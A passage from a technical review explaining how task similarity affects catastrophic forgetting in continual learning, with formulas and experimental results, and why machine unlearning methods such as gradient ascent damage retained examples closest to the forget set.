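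Lin and colleagues state this four-task result without a condition on model size, but their formula produces it only when there are fewer than about 2.6 weights per training example. In larger models, more distance between the first two solutions increases forgetting. In their four-task digit experiment, forgetting rose when the first two sets had more digits in common, as predicted. They also found that when four or six tasks are divided equally between two categories, alternating the categories gives the least forgetting.

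### Spare capacity

The same measure of similarity between datasets may correspond to different angles in different models. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) examined this by making the second task a randomly rotated copy of the first. The labels stay the same, but the inputs rotate within a randomly chosen part of the input space, and α is the share of dimensions that rotate. At α = 0 the tasks are identical, and at α = 1 the rotation affects every dimension.

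In a model with very many spare weights, the worst-case average forgetting is

α²(1 − α)².

Goldfarb and colleagues divide the forgetting by the scale of the data and the solution to make models of different sizes comparable. We can derive the formula from one example of length 1 whose right answer is 1. In a space with many dimensions, the inner product between the example and its rotated copy is close to 1 − α, because the rotated part points in an almost unrelated direction. After learning the original, the model therefore outputs about 1 − α for the copy, an error of about α. Correcting this error changes the output for the original by about α(1 − α), and squaring that change gives the formula, α²(1 − α)². Its maximum is 0.0625, at α = 0.5.

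At the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit one task, forgetting is instead 2α, so it rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. Only one set of weights fits the second task, so training on it produces those weights whatever the model learned before. The average squared distance between the old and new solutions is proportional to 2α. With a full rotation, they are as far apart, on average, as two unrelated vectors of the same length.

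Between these extremes, forgetting depends on the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions in the training examples. The table uses the full formula for models with many weights, leaving out a correction that shrinks as the number of weights grows.

| Rank as a share of the number of weights | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
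| 10% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Even when a task uses only 10 per cent of the available directions, a full rotation causes about twice as much forgetting as a half rotation. The full rotation causes less forgetting only when the task uses fewer than about 5 per cent of the directions. In this model, forgetting therefore peaks at intermediate similarity only when there is much more spare capacity than the minimum needed to fit both tasks.

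Extra capacity also reduces forgetting less when tasks are moderately similar. Going from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces forgetting from 0.12 to 0.01 for the full rotation, but leaves it at 0.06 for the half rotation. A larger model can make unrelated tasks almost perpendicular, but it cannot remove the similarity between a task and a partly rotated copy of it.

The results at the interpolation threshold are consistent with the angle example, because a completely random rotation produces intermediate similarity in a small model and very low similarity in a large one. With two weights and one training example, the average angle is about 45 degrees, which is the worst case in the angle example. With 10,000 weights, the typical cosine is about 0.01, so the same rotation makes the tasks almost perpendicular.

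Goldfarb and colleagues ran simulations with average rather than worst-case data and found the same difference. With 3,000 weights, forgetting was highest at intermediate similarity, and with 500 it was highest for the most dissimilar tasks. Both results held whether they measured error on the training examples or on new data.

They then tested neural networks on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and letters. For each new task, they shuffled only the pixels inside a central square. The square's sides ranged from 0 pixels, which made the tasks identical, to 28 pixels, which shuffled the whole image. The networks had two layers and learned up to four tasks.

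With 400 hidden units, forgetting was highest for squares with sides of about 16 to 24 pixels, or 33 to 73 per cent of the image. Fully shuffled images caused less forgetting. These results are errors on test images, averaged over ten runs.

Goldfarb and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 hidden units for digits and 40 for letters. These smaller networks could still fit the training data and had similar test error on a single task. The hump was much weaker, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. This agrees with the linear theory, although a network's width is not the same as the share of unused directions in a linear model.

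A separate check supports using pixel shuffling as a measure of similarity. The average correlation between the NTK features of original and shuffled digits fell steadily as the square grew, so a similar hump in feature overlap did not cause the hump in forgetting. Shuffled images are still an artificial test, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge criticism that such tasks are relatively easy and give an overly favourable picture of real problems.

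A model with spare capacity can forget little because it has learned little that applies to new data. In the model of Lin and colleagues, forgetting approaches zero as the number of weights grows while the number of examples stays fixed. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that such a model performs no better than one that always outputs zero.

### Repeated tasks and longer sequences

If the model alternates between two compatible tasks, the most harmful angle becomes smaller with each round. After k training phases in total, and an even number of them, the worst-case squared loss on task 1 in the two-weight example is

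(cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹ sin²θ.

After one round, k is 2 and the formula gives the original hump. After ten rounds, k is 20, and the loss at 10 degrees has fallen from 0.029 to 0.017, while the losses at 45 and 80 degrees are below 0.001. The most harmful angle satisfies sin²θ = 1/k, so it falls from 45 degrees after one round to about 13 degrees after ten and 4 degrees after a hundred.

Similar tasks become the worst case because the model improves on them more slowly. After the first phase, each further phase multiplies the distance between the current weights and w\* by cos θ. At 45 degrees this removes 29 per cent of the remaining distance, but at 10 degrees it removes only 1.5 per cent. Repetition reduces the damage at every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, but least at the small ones.

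The model's weights can still be far from w\* when it has almost stopped making errors on either task. When the angle is very small, most of the remaining distance can lie in a direction that hardly affects either output. This is why Evron and colleagues could prove an upper limit on forgetting that holds at every angle, even though no such limit exists for how long the weights take to approach w\*.

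They also proved upper bounds on forgetting for more than two compatible tasks. When T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case average forgetting after k phases is at most T²/√k, once the model has been through more than T cycles. When each phase uses a randomly chosen task, the bound on expected forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/k and does not depend on the number of tasks. So repetition eventually removes the forgetting, even for the worst combination of angles.

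A long sequence of tasks without repetition can cause much more forgetting than two tasks. Suppose the model learns ten tasks, each at 10 degrees to the one before, so that the last is perpendicular to the first. If the model went straight from the first task to the last, it would forget nothing. When it also learns the tasks in between, the worst-case squared loss on the first task is 0.76. With 91 tasks in steps of 1 degree, the loss is 0.97.

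Each small step corrects little of the model's error but turns the remaining error towards directions that the first task uses. Evron and colleagues used this effect to construct sequences in which the average forgetting over all the tasks comes arbitrarily close to 1, the highest possible value in their setting. Each task in these sequences is very similar to the one before it, and learning the new task causes almost no forgetting of the previous one. The damage to the earliest tasks is apparent only if we test the model on them again at the end.

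## Feature reuse and the meaning of similarity in trained networks

The linear models that produce the hump have fixed features. In a network that learns its features, training on a second task can damage performance on the first in two ways. It can change the features, so that the same input produces different activations, or it can change the readout, which is the set of weights that turn activations into an answer.

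Two tasks can be similar in their features, in their readouts or in both. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) illustrates the difference with two pairs of image tasks. A network could use the same features to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd and whether it is greater than 4, but it would need different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features, but the same readout could turn either set into a count.

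### Two teachers and one student

To control both kinds of similarity, Lee and colleagues defined each of two tasks by a teacher, a fixed network that labels random inputs. A student network trains to match the first teacher's outputs, then the second's. When the teacher changes, the student continues training the same first-layer weights, which determine its features, but gets a new output head, a separate set of readout weights for the second task. The old head stays fixed, so all forgetting comes from changes in the features.

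In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit (a single number computed between input and output) and the student has two, which is enough to learn both teachers. Similarity is the cosine between the two teachers' input weights. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error over time, and simulations with 10,000 input numbers matched them closely. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity. With perpendicular teachers, the error on the first task stayed flat for a while and then rose a little. With identical teachers, it rose quickly and then fell most of the way back.

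Learning the same task twice causes some forgetting because the new head starts with random weights. The student's answers are wrong at first even though its features are right, and the large residual causes gradient descent to change the features as well as the head. Ramasesh and colleagues found a related effect in image networks. When they trained only the new head for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, the network forgot less of the old task and learned the new one about as well.

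Readout similarity can only be varied in teachers with many hidden units. The equations for that case are hard to analyse, so Lee and colleagues relied on numerical experiments in which they set the two similarities separately. The best and worst combinations depended on when they measured forgetting.

| Measure | Least forgetting | Most forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forgetting at any time after the switch | Perpendicular features, identical readouts | High combined similarity, in a narrow band |
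| Forgetting at the end of training | Identical features, identical readouts | Moderate combined similarity |

Two tasks that are very similar but not identical can therefore cause a large temporary error that later training mostly corrects, so they would seem harmful to a developer who stops training early but might not after longer training. For a given combined similarity, forgetting was worst when the two tasks' features were about as similar as their readouts. When only one of these similarities varied, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value.

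Readout similarity matters even though each task has its own head. Ramasesh and colleagues explain why using a version of their frozen-feature model with two heads and a trainable layer of weights below them. The change in an old output is again a sum of kernel values multiplied by error signals, now scaled by the inner product of the two heads. The error signal from the second task passes backwards through the new head, so it moves the activations along that head's direction. The old head responds only to movement along its own direction. If the heads are perpendicular, the old outputs stay the same however much the features overlap. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that forgetting began faster when the readouts were more similar.

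Similarity also had mixed effects on the second task. Small students learned faster just after the switch when their two teachers were more similar. Later, only students with nearly perpendicular teachers learned the second task well, while the others remained on a plateau. A student starting from random weights would have learned the same second teacher without difficulty.

### Reusing a unit or recruiting an idle one

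*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) tracks the small student's two hidden units to find out why intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting. By the end of the first task, one unit closely matches the first teacher and the other is almost idle. The student could avoid forgetting by leaving the specialised unit unchanged and using the idle one for the second teacher. Ordinary training reaches this solution only when the teachers are very different.

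| Similarity of the teachers | Specialised unit | Idle unit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Moves briefly, then returns | Stays mostly idle | Low |
| Intermediate | Moves partly towards the second teacher | Becomes partly active | High |
| Perpendicular | Hardly moves | Learns the second teacher | Low |

The name comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who remarked that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail. Here the hammer is the specialised unit, which training applies to tasks it only partly suits.

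Two opposite trends produce the hump. The more similar the teachers are, the faster the specialised unit moves after the switch, but the less its reuse harms the first task, because the second teacher's weights are closer to the first's. We can calculate the harm from complete reuse in this model by giving the unit the second teacher's input weights and leaving the old head unchanged. The first-task error, defined as half the mean squared difference, would then be 0.33 for perpendicular teachers, 0.17 at a similarity of 0.5 and zero for identical ones. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.17, so at a similarity of 0.5, complete reuse would be about as bad for the first task as losing the unit altogether.

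This resembles the trade-off between overlap and residual in the linear models. At low similarity the specialised unit hardly moves, and at high similarity its movement does little lasting harm. At intermediate similarity it moves a fair distance and the movement does more lasting harm.

Lee and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They made the second task more or less similar to the first by blending the two tasks' images and labels. They measured a unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they blocked its output. The first task relied mostly on one or two units. The more similar the tasks were, the more the second task tended to rely on the same units, and forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity. This test isolates the effect of similarity less well than the one with teachers,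 because blending changes the inputs as well as the right answers. Any two sets of pictures also share simple features such as edges, so even the unblended tasks were somewhat similar.

The account also helps explain when two common remedies work. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the earlier task. With a strong enough penalty, the student used its idle unit at almost every level of similarity, though more similar tasks needed a stronger penalty. Replay mixes examples from the old task into training on the new one. At the highest replay rate that Lee and colleagues tested, it worked far better than EWC for identical or perpendicular teachers, but worse than EWC for some in between. For those intermediate pairs, resetting the student to random weights and then training it on both tasks gave lower error on both teachers, so the features from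 the first task were hurting performance even with the old examples available.

### Learned similarity in image networks

With real images, nobody sets the similarity of the features in advance. Ramasesh and colleagues showed how much this matters in two seemingly contradictory experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

In the first experiment, a network learned to distinguish two animals, such as deer and dogs. It then learned two more animals, such as cats and horses, or two vehicles, such as planes and cars. It forgot less when the second pair were also animals. In the second experiment, the network first learned four classes together, such as deer, dogs, ships and trucks, and then learned cats and horses. This time it forgot the similar classes, deer and dogs, more than ships and trucks.

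Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what the first task required the network to learn. Separating deer from dogs does not require a network to represent animals and vehicles differently. Both possible second tasks are therefore fairly similar to the first in the network's representations, but the vehicle task is less similar and so falls nearer the middle of the range. A network that has learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together already separates animals from vehicles, so a new animal task overlaps moderately with the old animal classes and very little with the vehicles. The same task of separating cats from horses can thus fall on either side of the peak in forgetting, depending on earlier training.

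They tested this explanation by changing the representations while keeping the two tasks the same. During the first task, they added a third class, "other", containing images from classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the first task's images. The network then forgot less during the second task. This is better evidence for the explanation than the original pair of experiments, which differed from each other in several ways.

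The next experiment varied the similarity gradually. A network with the additional "other" class first learned two animals or two vehicles. The second task then blended the first task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar pair, in proportions ranging from all old to all new. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions. As with Fashion-MNIST, a blend of two photographs is an unusual input, so the result does not show where the peak would lie for moderately similar natural images.

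A further experiment used more natural changes. A network learned to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into six broad categories, and then the animals in two of the categories changed. Among the medium mammals, for example, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. Among the four unchanged categories, accuracy fell mainly for large carnivores, the category nearest to the two that changed, and less for electrical devices, food containers and vehicles.

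Human categories predicted the pattern well but not perfectly. In one type of network, VGG, trucks behaved like an animal class in the four-class experiment. Performance on trucks dropped more after a new animal task than after a new vehicle task, the opposite of what the human categories would predict.

### Where forgetting occurs in the network

Ramasesh and colleagues also traced forgetting mainly to the network's later layers. They trained three types of image network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. During the second task, activations changed little in the early layers, near the input, but a lot in the later layers. Freezing the earliest layers hardly affected learning of the second task. Resetting the later layers to their values from before the second task significantly raised accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same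 number of early layers helped much less.

To check how much information about the first task remained after the second, they then trained a new linear readout on activations from throughout the network, using the first task's images and labels.

| Network | Accuracy before the second task | Accuracy after | Accuracy with the new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% |
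| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% |

The new readout recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in two of the networks and most of it in the third. To check whether retraining a readout on so many activations could produce good results by itself, the test was repeated on untrained networks, where accuracy was only 42 to 54 per cent. The new readout also relied more on the earlier layers than a readout trained before forgetting would have. Much of the information was therefore still in the networks, but the final layers no longer used it properly.

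### Capacity and readout

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference at the level of individual features. It treats a feature as a pattern in the input, such as the colour yellow, that a layer represents by a direction in its activations. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but then the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up noise from others.

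They measure how cleanly a layer represents feature i by its allocated capacity,

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²,

where φ_i is the feature's vector and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Suppose a layer has two features of length 1 at an angle of 45 degrees. Each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. If the first feature shrinks to half its length while the second stays the same, the first feature's capacity falls to 0.33.

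Training on a new task can reduce a feature's capacity by rotating it towards another feature, or by shrinking it when it overlaps with others, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Later layers cannot undo this loss. Training may also change a feature's direction or length without reducing its capacity, so the old readout extracts the wrong value. A new readout can then restore performance.

In their simplified model, where a readout w turns the features directly into an answer, one training step on a new task changes each feature by

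Δφ_i = η × (average of residual × activation of feature i) × w.

A feature does not change if it is inactive in the new task or if the residual is zero, because the update to each feature depends on its overlap with the new task multiplied by the residual. Weight decay is an exception because it shrinks features even when the new task does not use them.

The model was tested by training it on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features in a layer of 20 dimensions. The tests varied how many features the tasks shared and whether a shared feature counted in the same direction for each task. When the tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all features, the average loss relative to the original accuracy was as follows:

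| What the shared features contribute to the new task | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| The opposite of their old contribution | 33% |
| Close to nothing | 36% |
| The same as before | 21% |

The loss was highest when the old features were active but uninformative. In that case, training on the new task does nothing to preserve them. The gap between 33 and 36 per cent is small, though, so the clearer result is that the loss was lower when the old features contributed consistently.

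The 21 per cent loss contrasts with the teacher-student results, in which long-run forgetting was lowest for identical tasks. Here the features grew longer as each task reinforced them, and the old readouts, which had adapted to shorter vectors, gave answers on the wrong scale. With new readouts, the loss was close to zero. With opposite contributions, a loss of 16 per cent remained even with a new readout, although the features had become longer and gained capacity. Masip and colleagues attribute this remaining loss to a rearrangement of the features, after which noise from overlapping features no longer cancelled out as it had before.

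Masip and colleagues also studied a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic architecture as a language model. It learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a separate network that finds a common set of features in several versions of a model. In the last layer, each task's most important features faded as the model learned later tasks. Correcting the direction of the readout restored accuracy on the first task but improved it only slightly on the others.

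This seems to conflict with the near-complete recovery that Ramasesh and colleagues found, but the two tests used different activations. Their readout could use every layer, including early ones, while the correction in the vision transformer used only features near the output. Information can fade from the last layer and still be available in earlier layers. Masip and colleagues even found that earlier layers gained capacity as training continued, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found them mostly stable.

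The vision transformer results come from one small model with four random seeds, and a crosscoder only approximates the network's features. When all ten classes shared one output head, the features faded less and overlapped more. The main cause of forgetting may therefore depend on how the output head is set up, even when the images are the same.

### People and networks on the same task

People also reuse what they have learned, and this can interfere with older memories. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to about 300 people and to a matching set of small linear networks. Each learner memorised where six plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. The winter position was a fixed angle from the summer position, for example 120 degrees clockwise. The learners then studied six new plants,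 with the angle unchanged for one group, changed by 30 degrees for a second, and changed by 180 degrees for a third. Finally, they answered questions about the first six plants again, with no feedback on the winter positions.

The networks in the 30-degree group learned the new plants quickly, but afterwards they applied the new angle to the old plants. Those in the 180-degree group learned more slowly and returned to the old angle without interference. Holton and colleagues found that the principal angle between the hidden activations for the two sets of plants was 0 degrees in the 30-degree group and 90 degrees in the 180-degree group. The 30-degree networks had reused their features for the new plants, while the 180-degree networks had formed new ones.

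For these networks, the 180-degree rule is close to an unrelated task, although it might look like a case of contradictory answers. A network's full answer for a plant consists of two summer coordinates and two winter coordinates. If the new rule is 180 degrees away from the old one, the summer and winter coordinates make equal and opposite contributions to the inner product of an old answer and a new one, so the two sets of possible answers are perpendicular. In general, the angle between the sets is half the change in the rule, so the 30-degree change gives 15 degrees. A 90-degree change would give 45 degrees, but Holton and colleagues did not test one.

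People showed the same pattern in a weaker form. When they returned to the old plants, the 30-degree group was more likely than the 180-degree group to use the new rule (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 8 to 31 percentage points). This comparison excluded the 14 per cent of people who had failed to learn the second task.

The experiment tests only part of the hump. Interference meant using the new rule for old plants, so it could not be measured in the group whose two rules were the same. People in that group stayed accurate on the old plants, as the hump would predict, but three levels of similarity are too few to locate a peak. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) provides some support from another task. Its network showed interference when the two tasks depended on similar but not identical dimensions. When the dimensions were identical,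 learning was faster if the tasks also had similar structures. When the dimensions were perpendicular, similarity in structure made no difference.

People in the 30-degree group differed a lot. At the final test, 47.5 per cent mostly used the new rule for the old plants (Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers"), while the others mostly returned to the old rule ("splitters"). Holton and colleagues compared the two groups with networks that started with either small weights (the rich regime, where features change more) or large weights (the lazy regime).

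| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy on meeting the new plants | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers were better than splitters at applying the rule to new plants but worse at remembering individual positions. They were also worse at recalling which half of the experiment they had first seen a plant in (75.5 per cent correct, compared with 90.2 per cent for splitters). The rich networks applied the new rule to the old plants almost every time, while the lazy ones did so with a probability of 0.20. The angle between the two tasks' features was about 0.5 degrees in the rich networks and 75 degrees in the lazy ones, although both had trained on the same pair of rules.

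Changing the size of the starting weights alone can therefore reduce the overlap between two tasks from nearly complete to nearly none. The match with human behaviour suggests, but does not show, that splitters' brains represent the two tasks separately, because Holton and colleagues measured only behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning and language models

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect of similarity in this setting and found no clear hump. The learner had to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible. After 2,500 practice runs, it trained on a changed version of the network, then returned to the original. Graham repeated this 100 times for networks of three sizes, with ten degrees of change.

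On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar pairs, about twice the level for slightly less similar ones. It rose again for very different pairs, so the pattern was closer to a U shape than an inverted U. On the largest size, similarity had no visible effect, but that set contained none of the most similar pairs. Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself.

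This is weak evidence against the hump. The study is a master's thesis, its results varied widely between runs, and it included few pairs at either end of the similarity range. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an improvement also counts as forgetting.

The learner also had no hidden features, only a table with a separate value for each action at each location. Two entries were either the same or separate, so the table lacked the partly shared directions that produce the hump in the linear models. The highly similar networks of paths may instead have required contradictory answers, because moving one connection changed the value that the same entry needed. Testing for the hump in reinforcement learning would require a neural network that learns its own features.

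For language models, the closest result concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified model that reads examples of several tasks in one prompt. The model combines information from all the tasks it has read so far, so later examples can change its answers on an earlier task. They conclude that later tasks interfere more if they are similar to the earlier one, and that perpendicular tasks interfere least. They measure forgetting as the squared change in the model's prediction, so improvements also count as forgetting.

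We can't infer from that result what happens when fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. In these studies, the evidence for the hump in networks that learn their features comes from small synthetic networks and image classifiers, not from fine-tuned language models.

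## Why unlearning harms the closest knowledge most

Forgetting can be low when a new task closely resembles an old one, because the model has little left to correct. But unlearning usually requires a large change in the model's behavior on the forget set, even when the retained examples closely resemble it. Because this change does not shrink as the overlap grows, performance tends to drop most on the retained examples closest to the forget set.

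### Learning and removal in the linear model

Suppose a linear model with fixed features fits two examples exactly, one to forget and one to keep. Their inputs have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c. Gradient steps on the forgotten example change the weights only in the direction of its input. If these steps move its output by one unit, they move the kept example's output by c, and the kept example's squared error rises from zero to c².

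In the two-weight example of learning with compatible labels, the overlap is also c, but the residual is at most √(1 − c²), so the squared error on the old example is at most c²(1 − c²).

| Cosine similarity | Learning a compatible task, worst case | Removing an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The curve for learning peaks at a cosine of 0.71, while the curve for removal keeps rising. They almost meet at low similarity, where learning also needs a correction of nearly one unit.

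The figures for learning follow from the analysis by Evron and colleagues. The figures for removal come from a simple calculation, not a published result. They assume that the method trains only on the forgotten example, that the required change is one unit at every similarity, and that nothing protects the neighbour. Under these assumptions, removal resembles learning contradictory answers, where the damage also keeps rising with similarity.

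### Gradient ascent on one example

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, call this effect localized collateral forgetting. They compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference rather than with the original model, so a loss that retraining would also cause does not count as damage. They prove three propositions about where the remaining damage falls.

Proposition 3.1 concerns linear regression with more examples than weights. The answers contain random noise, so the model cannot fit all of them exactly. The method deletes one example and takes T steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. If the deleted input has length 1 and the step size is η, each step multiplies the error on that example by 1 + 2η. The output for a retained neighbour, also of length 1, moves by

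c × [(1 + 2η)ᵀ − 1] × (initial error on the deleted example),

where T is an exponent and the error is the output minus the right answer. With a step size of 0.05, a neighbour at a cosine of 0.9 moves by 1.4 times the initial error after ten steps and by 5.2 times after twenty. At a cosine of 0.1, the figures are 0.16 and 0.57.

Averaged over the noise, the unlearned model's squared error on the neighbour exceeds the retrained model's by an amount proportional to c², as in the calculation above, apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. More or larger steps raise the whole curve without changing its shape. When the dataset is large, the retrained model hardly differs from the original, so the ascent steps cause nearly all of the excess.

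The noise is essential to this result. If the model fitted the deleted example perfectly, the gradient of the squared error would be zero and gradient ascent would never start.

### Random labels and the span of the forget set

Proposition 3.2 concerns a classifier with two possible answers and at least as many weights as examples. The model outputs a logit, a number that is converted into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50 per cent and a logit of 4 means 98 per cent. At each step, the method draws new random labels for the forget set and trains the model on them.

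Without weight decay, a retained example's logit differs from its value in the retrained model by

Σ αᵢ × (change in the logit of forgotten example i).

The coefficients αᵢ give the combination of forgotten inputs closest to the retained example, which is the example's projection onto the span of the forget set. If the forget set has one input of length 1, the only coefficient is that input's inner product with the retained example, which equals c when the retained example also has length 1.

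When a model is trained to forget several examples, a retained example's similarity to the nearest one can understate the damage to it. Suppose two forgotten inputs are perpendicular, and a retained neighbour has a cosine of 0.7 with each. About 98 per cent of the neighbour's squared length then lies in their span. If training lowers both forgotten logits by 3, the neighbour's logit falls by 4.2, twice as much as it would with only one in the forget set. But if the two forgotten examples originally had opposite labels, training might lower one logit by 3 and raise the other by 3. The effects would then cancel, and the neighbour's logit would not change despite the high overlap.

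Weight decay adds a second term that shrinks every logit. If training continues to convergence, the average logit approaches 0 for every input, including those far from the forget set, so the damage is local only while this shrinkage remains small. Dolgova and Stich note that developers usually stop random-label training after a few passes through the data, which makes the local case more relevant in practice.

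### Retained examples and unseen neighbours

A natural remedy is to train on the correct labels of the retained data at the same time. Proposition 3.3 covers the strongest version of this remedy, which uses the whole retain set, training to convergence and almost no weight decay. The logits on all retained training examples then match those of the retrained model. The logits on new inputs can still differ, because training on random labels also forces the average logit on the forget set to 0. The difference affects any new input whose features lie partly in the directions of the forgotten examples.

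Two weights are enough to show the difference. Suppose the retained input is (1, 0), with a logit of 4, and the forgotten input is (0.8, 0.6). The retrained model has the weights (4, 0), so it gives the forgotten input a logit of 3.2. Random labels with full fine-tuning instead lead to the weights (4, −5.3), which give logits of 4 and 0. The probabilities for the original answer are as follows:

| Input | Retrained model | Random labels with fine-tuning |
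|---|---|---|
| Retained example | 98% | 98% |
| New input halfway between the two examples | 97% | 88% |
| New input four-fifths of the way to the forgotten example | 97% | 69% |
| Forgotten example | 96% | 50% |

Checking the retained training data would show no damage here, so a developer would need to test new inputs close to the forget set and compare the results with those from a retrained model or a good substitute.

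### Damage in image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich looked for the same pattern in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed the digit 9 and compared how much accuracy each remaining digit lost with how similar it was to 9 in the network's representations. With both random labels and gradient ascent, the digits more similar to 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining. The results are averages over ten repeats, but the trend is based on only nine digits.

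They also deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100. One of the methods they compared was influence unlearning, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how removing the examples would change the weights.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
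| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points across all retained images, but by 33 points on retained couches. Couches were hit much harder than the average retained image, but they made up only about 0.5 per cent of the retained set and about an eighth of the newly misclassified images, so most of the new errors were on other images. After gradient ascent, the model was also slightly more accurate on the deleted couches than on the retained ones, whereas after retraining its accuracy on the two groups differed by 52 points.

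Fine-tuning on the retained images gives the model no target for the deleted ones. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on retained couches and 5.8 points on all retained images, so the damage was not concentrated near the forget set. This fits the explanation that damage near the forget set comes from correcting the model's outputs on that set.

Gradient ascent gave a similar result when Dolgova and Stich deleted half of five other classes. Accuracy on the retained half was 28 to 43 points lower than after retraining. In a further test on photographs of house numbers, the version of gradient ascent they selected changed the model too little to remove the deleted images or harm similar ones. The model still classified every deleted image correctly, and its accuracy on retained images stayed at 100 per cent.

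Retained couch images share a label and many features with the deleted ones. Some of the damage may come from the shared readout, because training against the answer "couch" affects every image that needs that answer. The digit experiment avoids this problem, since no remaining image has the label 9. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2026) also reports damage across class boundaries. Removing a class left overall accuracy on retained data high, but accuracy dropped sharply among the 2, 5 or 10 per cent of retained examples closest to that class.

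### Target mismatch

Dolgova and Stich attribute the local damage to target mismatch, in which unlearning pushes the model towards answers that a retrained model would not give. In the two-weight example, the retrained model gives the forgotten input a probability of 96 per cent, but random labels push it to 50 per cent. Because the forgotten input shares features with its neighbours, this unnecessary correction also changes the model's answers for them.

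The right target for unlearning is the behaviour of a model retrained without the deleted data, which depends on what data remains. When half of a class was deleted, the retrained model correctly classified 47 per cent of the deleted couches but 86 per cent of the deleted roads. When 90 per cent of the couches were deleted, it classified only 17 per cent of them correctly. Training on random labels does not account for these differences, and gradient ascent has no defined target.

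In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty the problem of missing targets. A method should raise the loss on a forgotten example only to its level in a retrained model, but that level is unknown, and examples reach it at different times. When they tracked an existing unlearning method on CIFAR-10, the model's behaviour on many forgotten examples came close to the retrained model's and then moved past it.

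They also tested unlearning with known targets. They retrained models without the forget set, then fine-tuned the original models to match the retrained outputs on the forgotten examples and a sample of the retained ones. The fine-tuned models came close to the retrained ones on the forget set, the retain set and new data. Fine-tuning used less than 5 per cent of the computation needed for retraining, not counting the computation needed to produce the targets. Gradient ascent from the same original models did much worse. The sample of retained examples probably helped too, but the result shows that gradient updates can remove data accurately when they have suitable targets. Dolgova and Stich propose Local Teacher Distillation, which estimates such targets with a small model trained on nearby retained examples.

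For a forget set chosen at random, the correct accuracy is easy to predict. The retrained model has never trained on these examples, so to it they are like any other new data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, proved that the chance of a difference of at least ε between its accuracy on the forget set and on new data is at most

2 exp(−2mε²),

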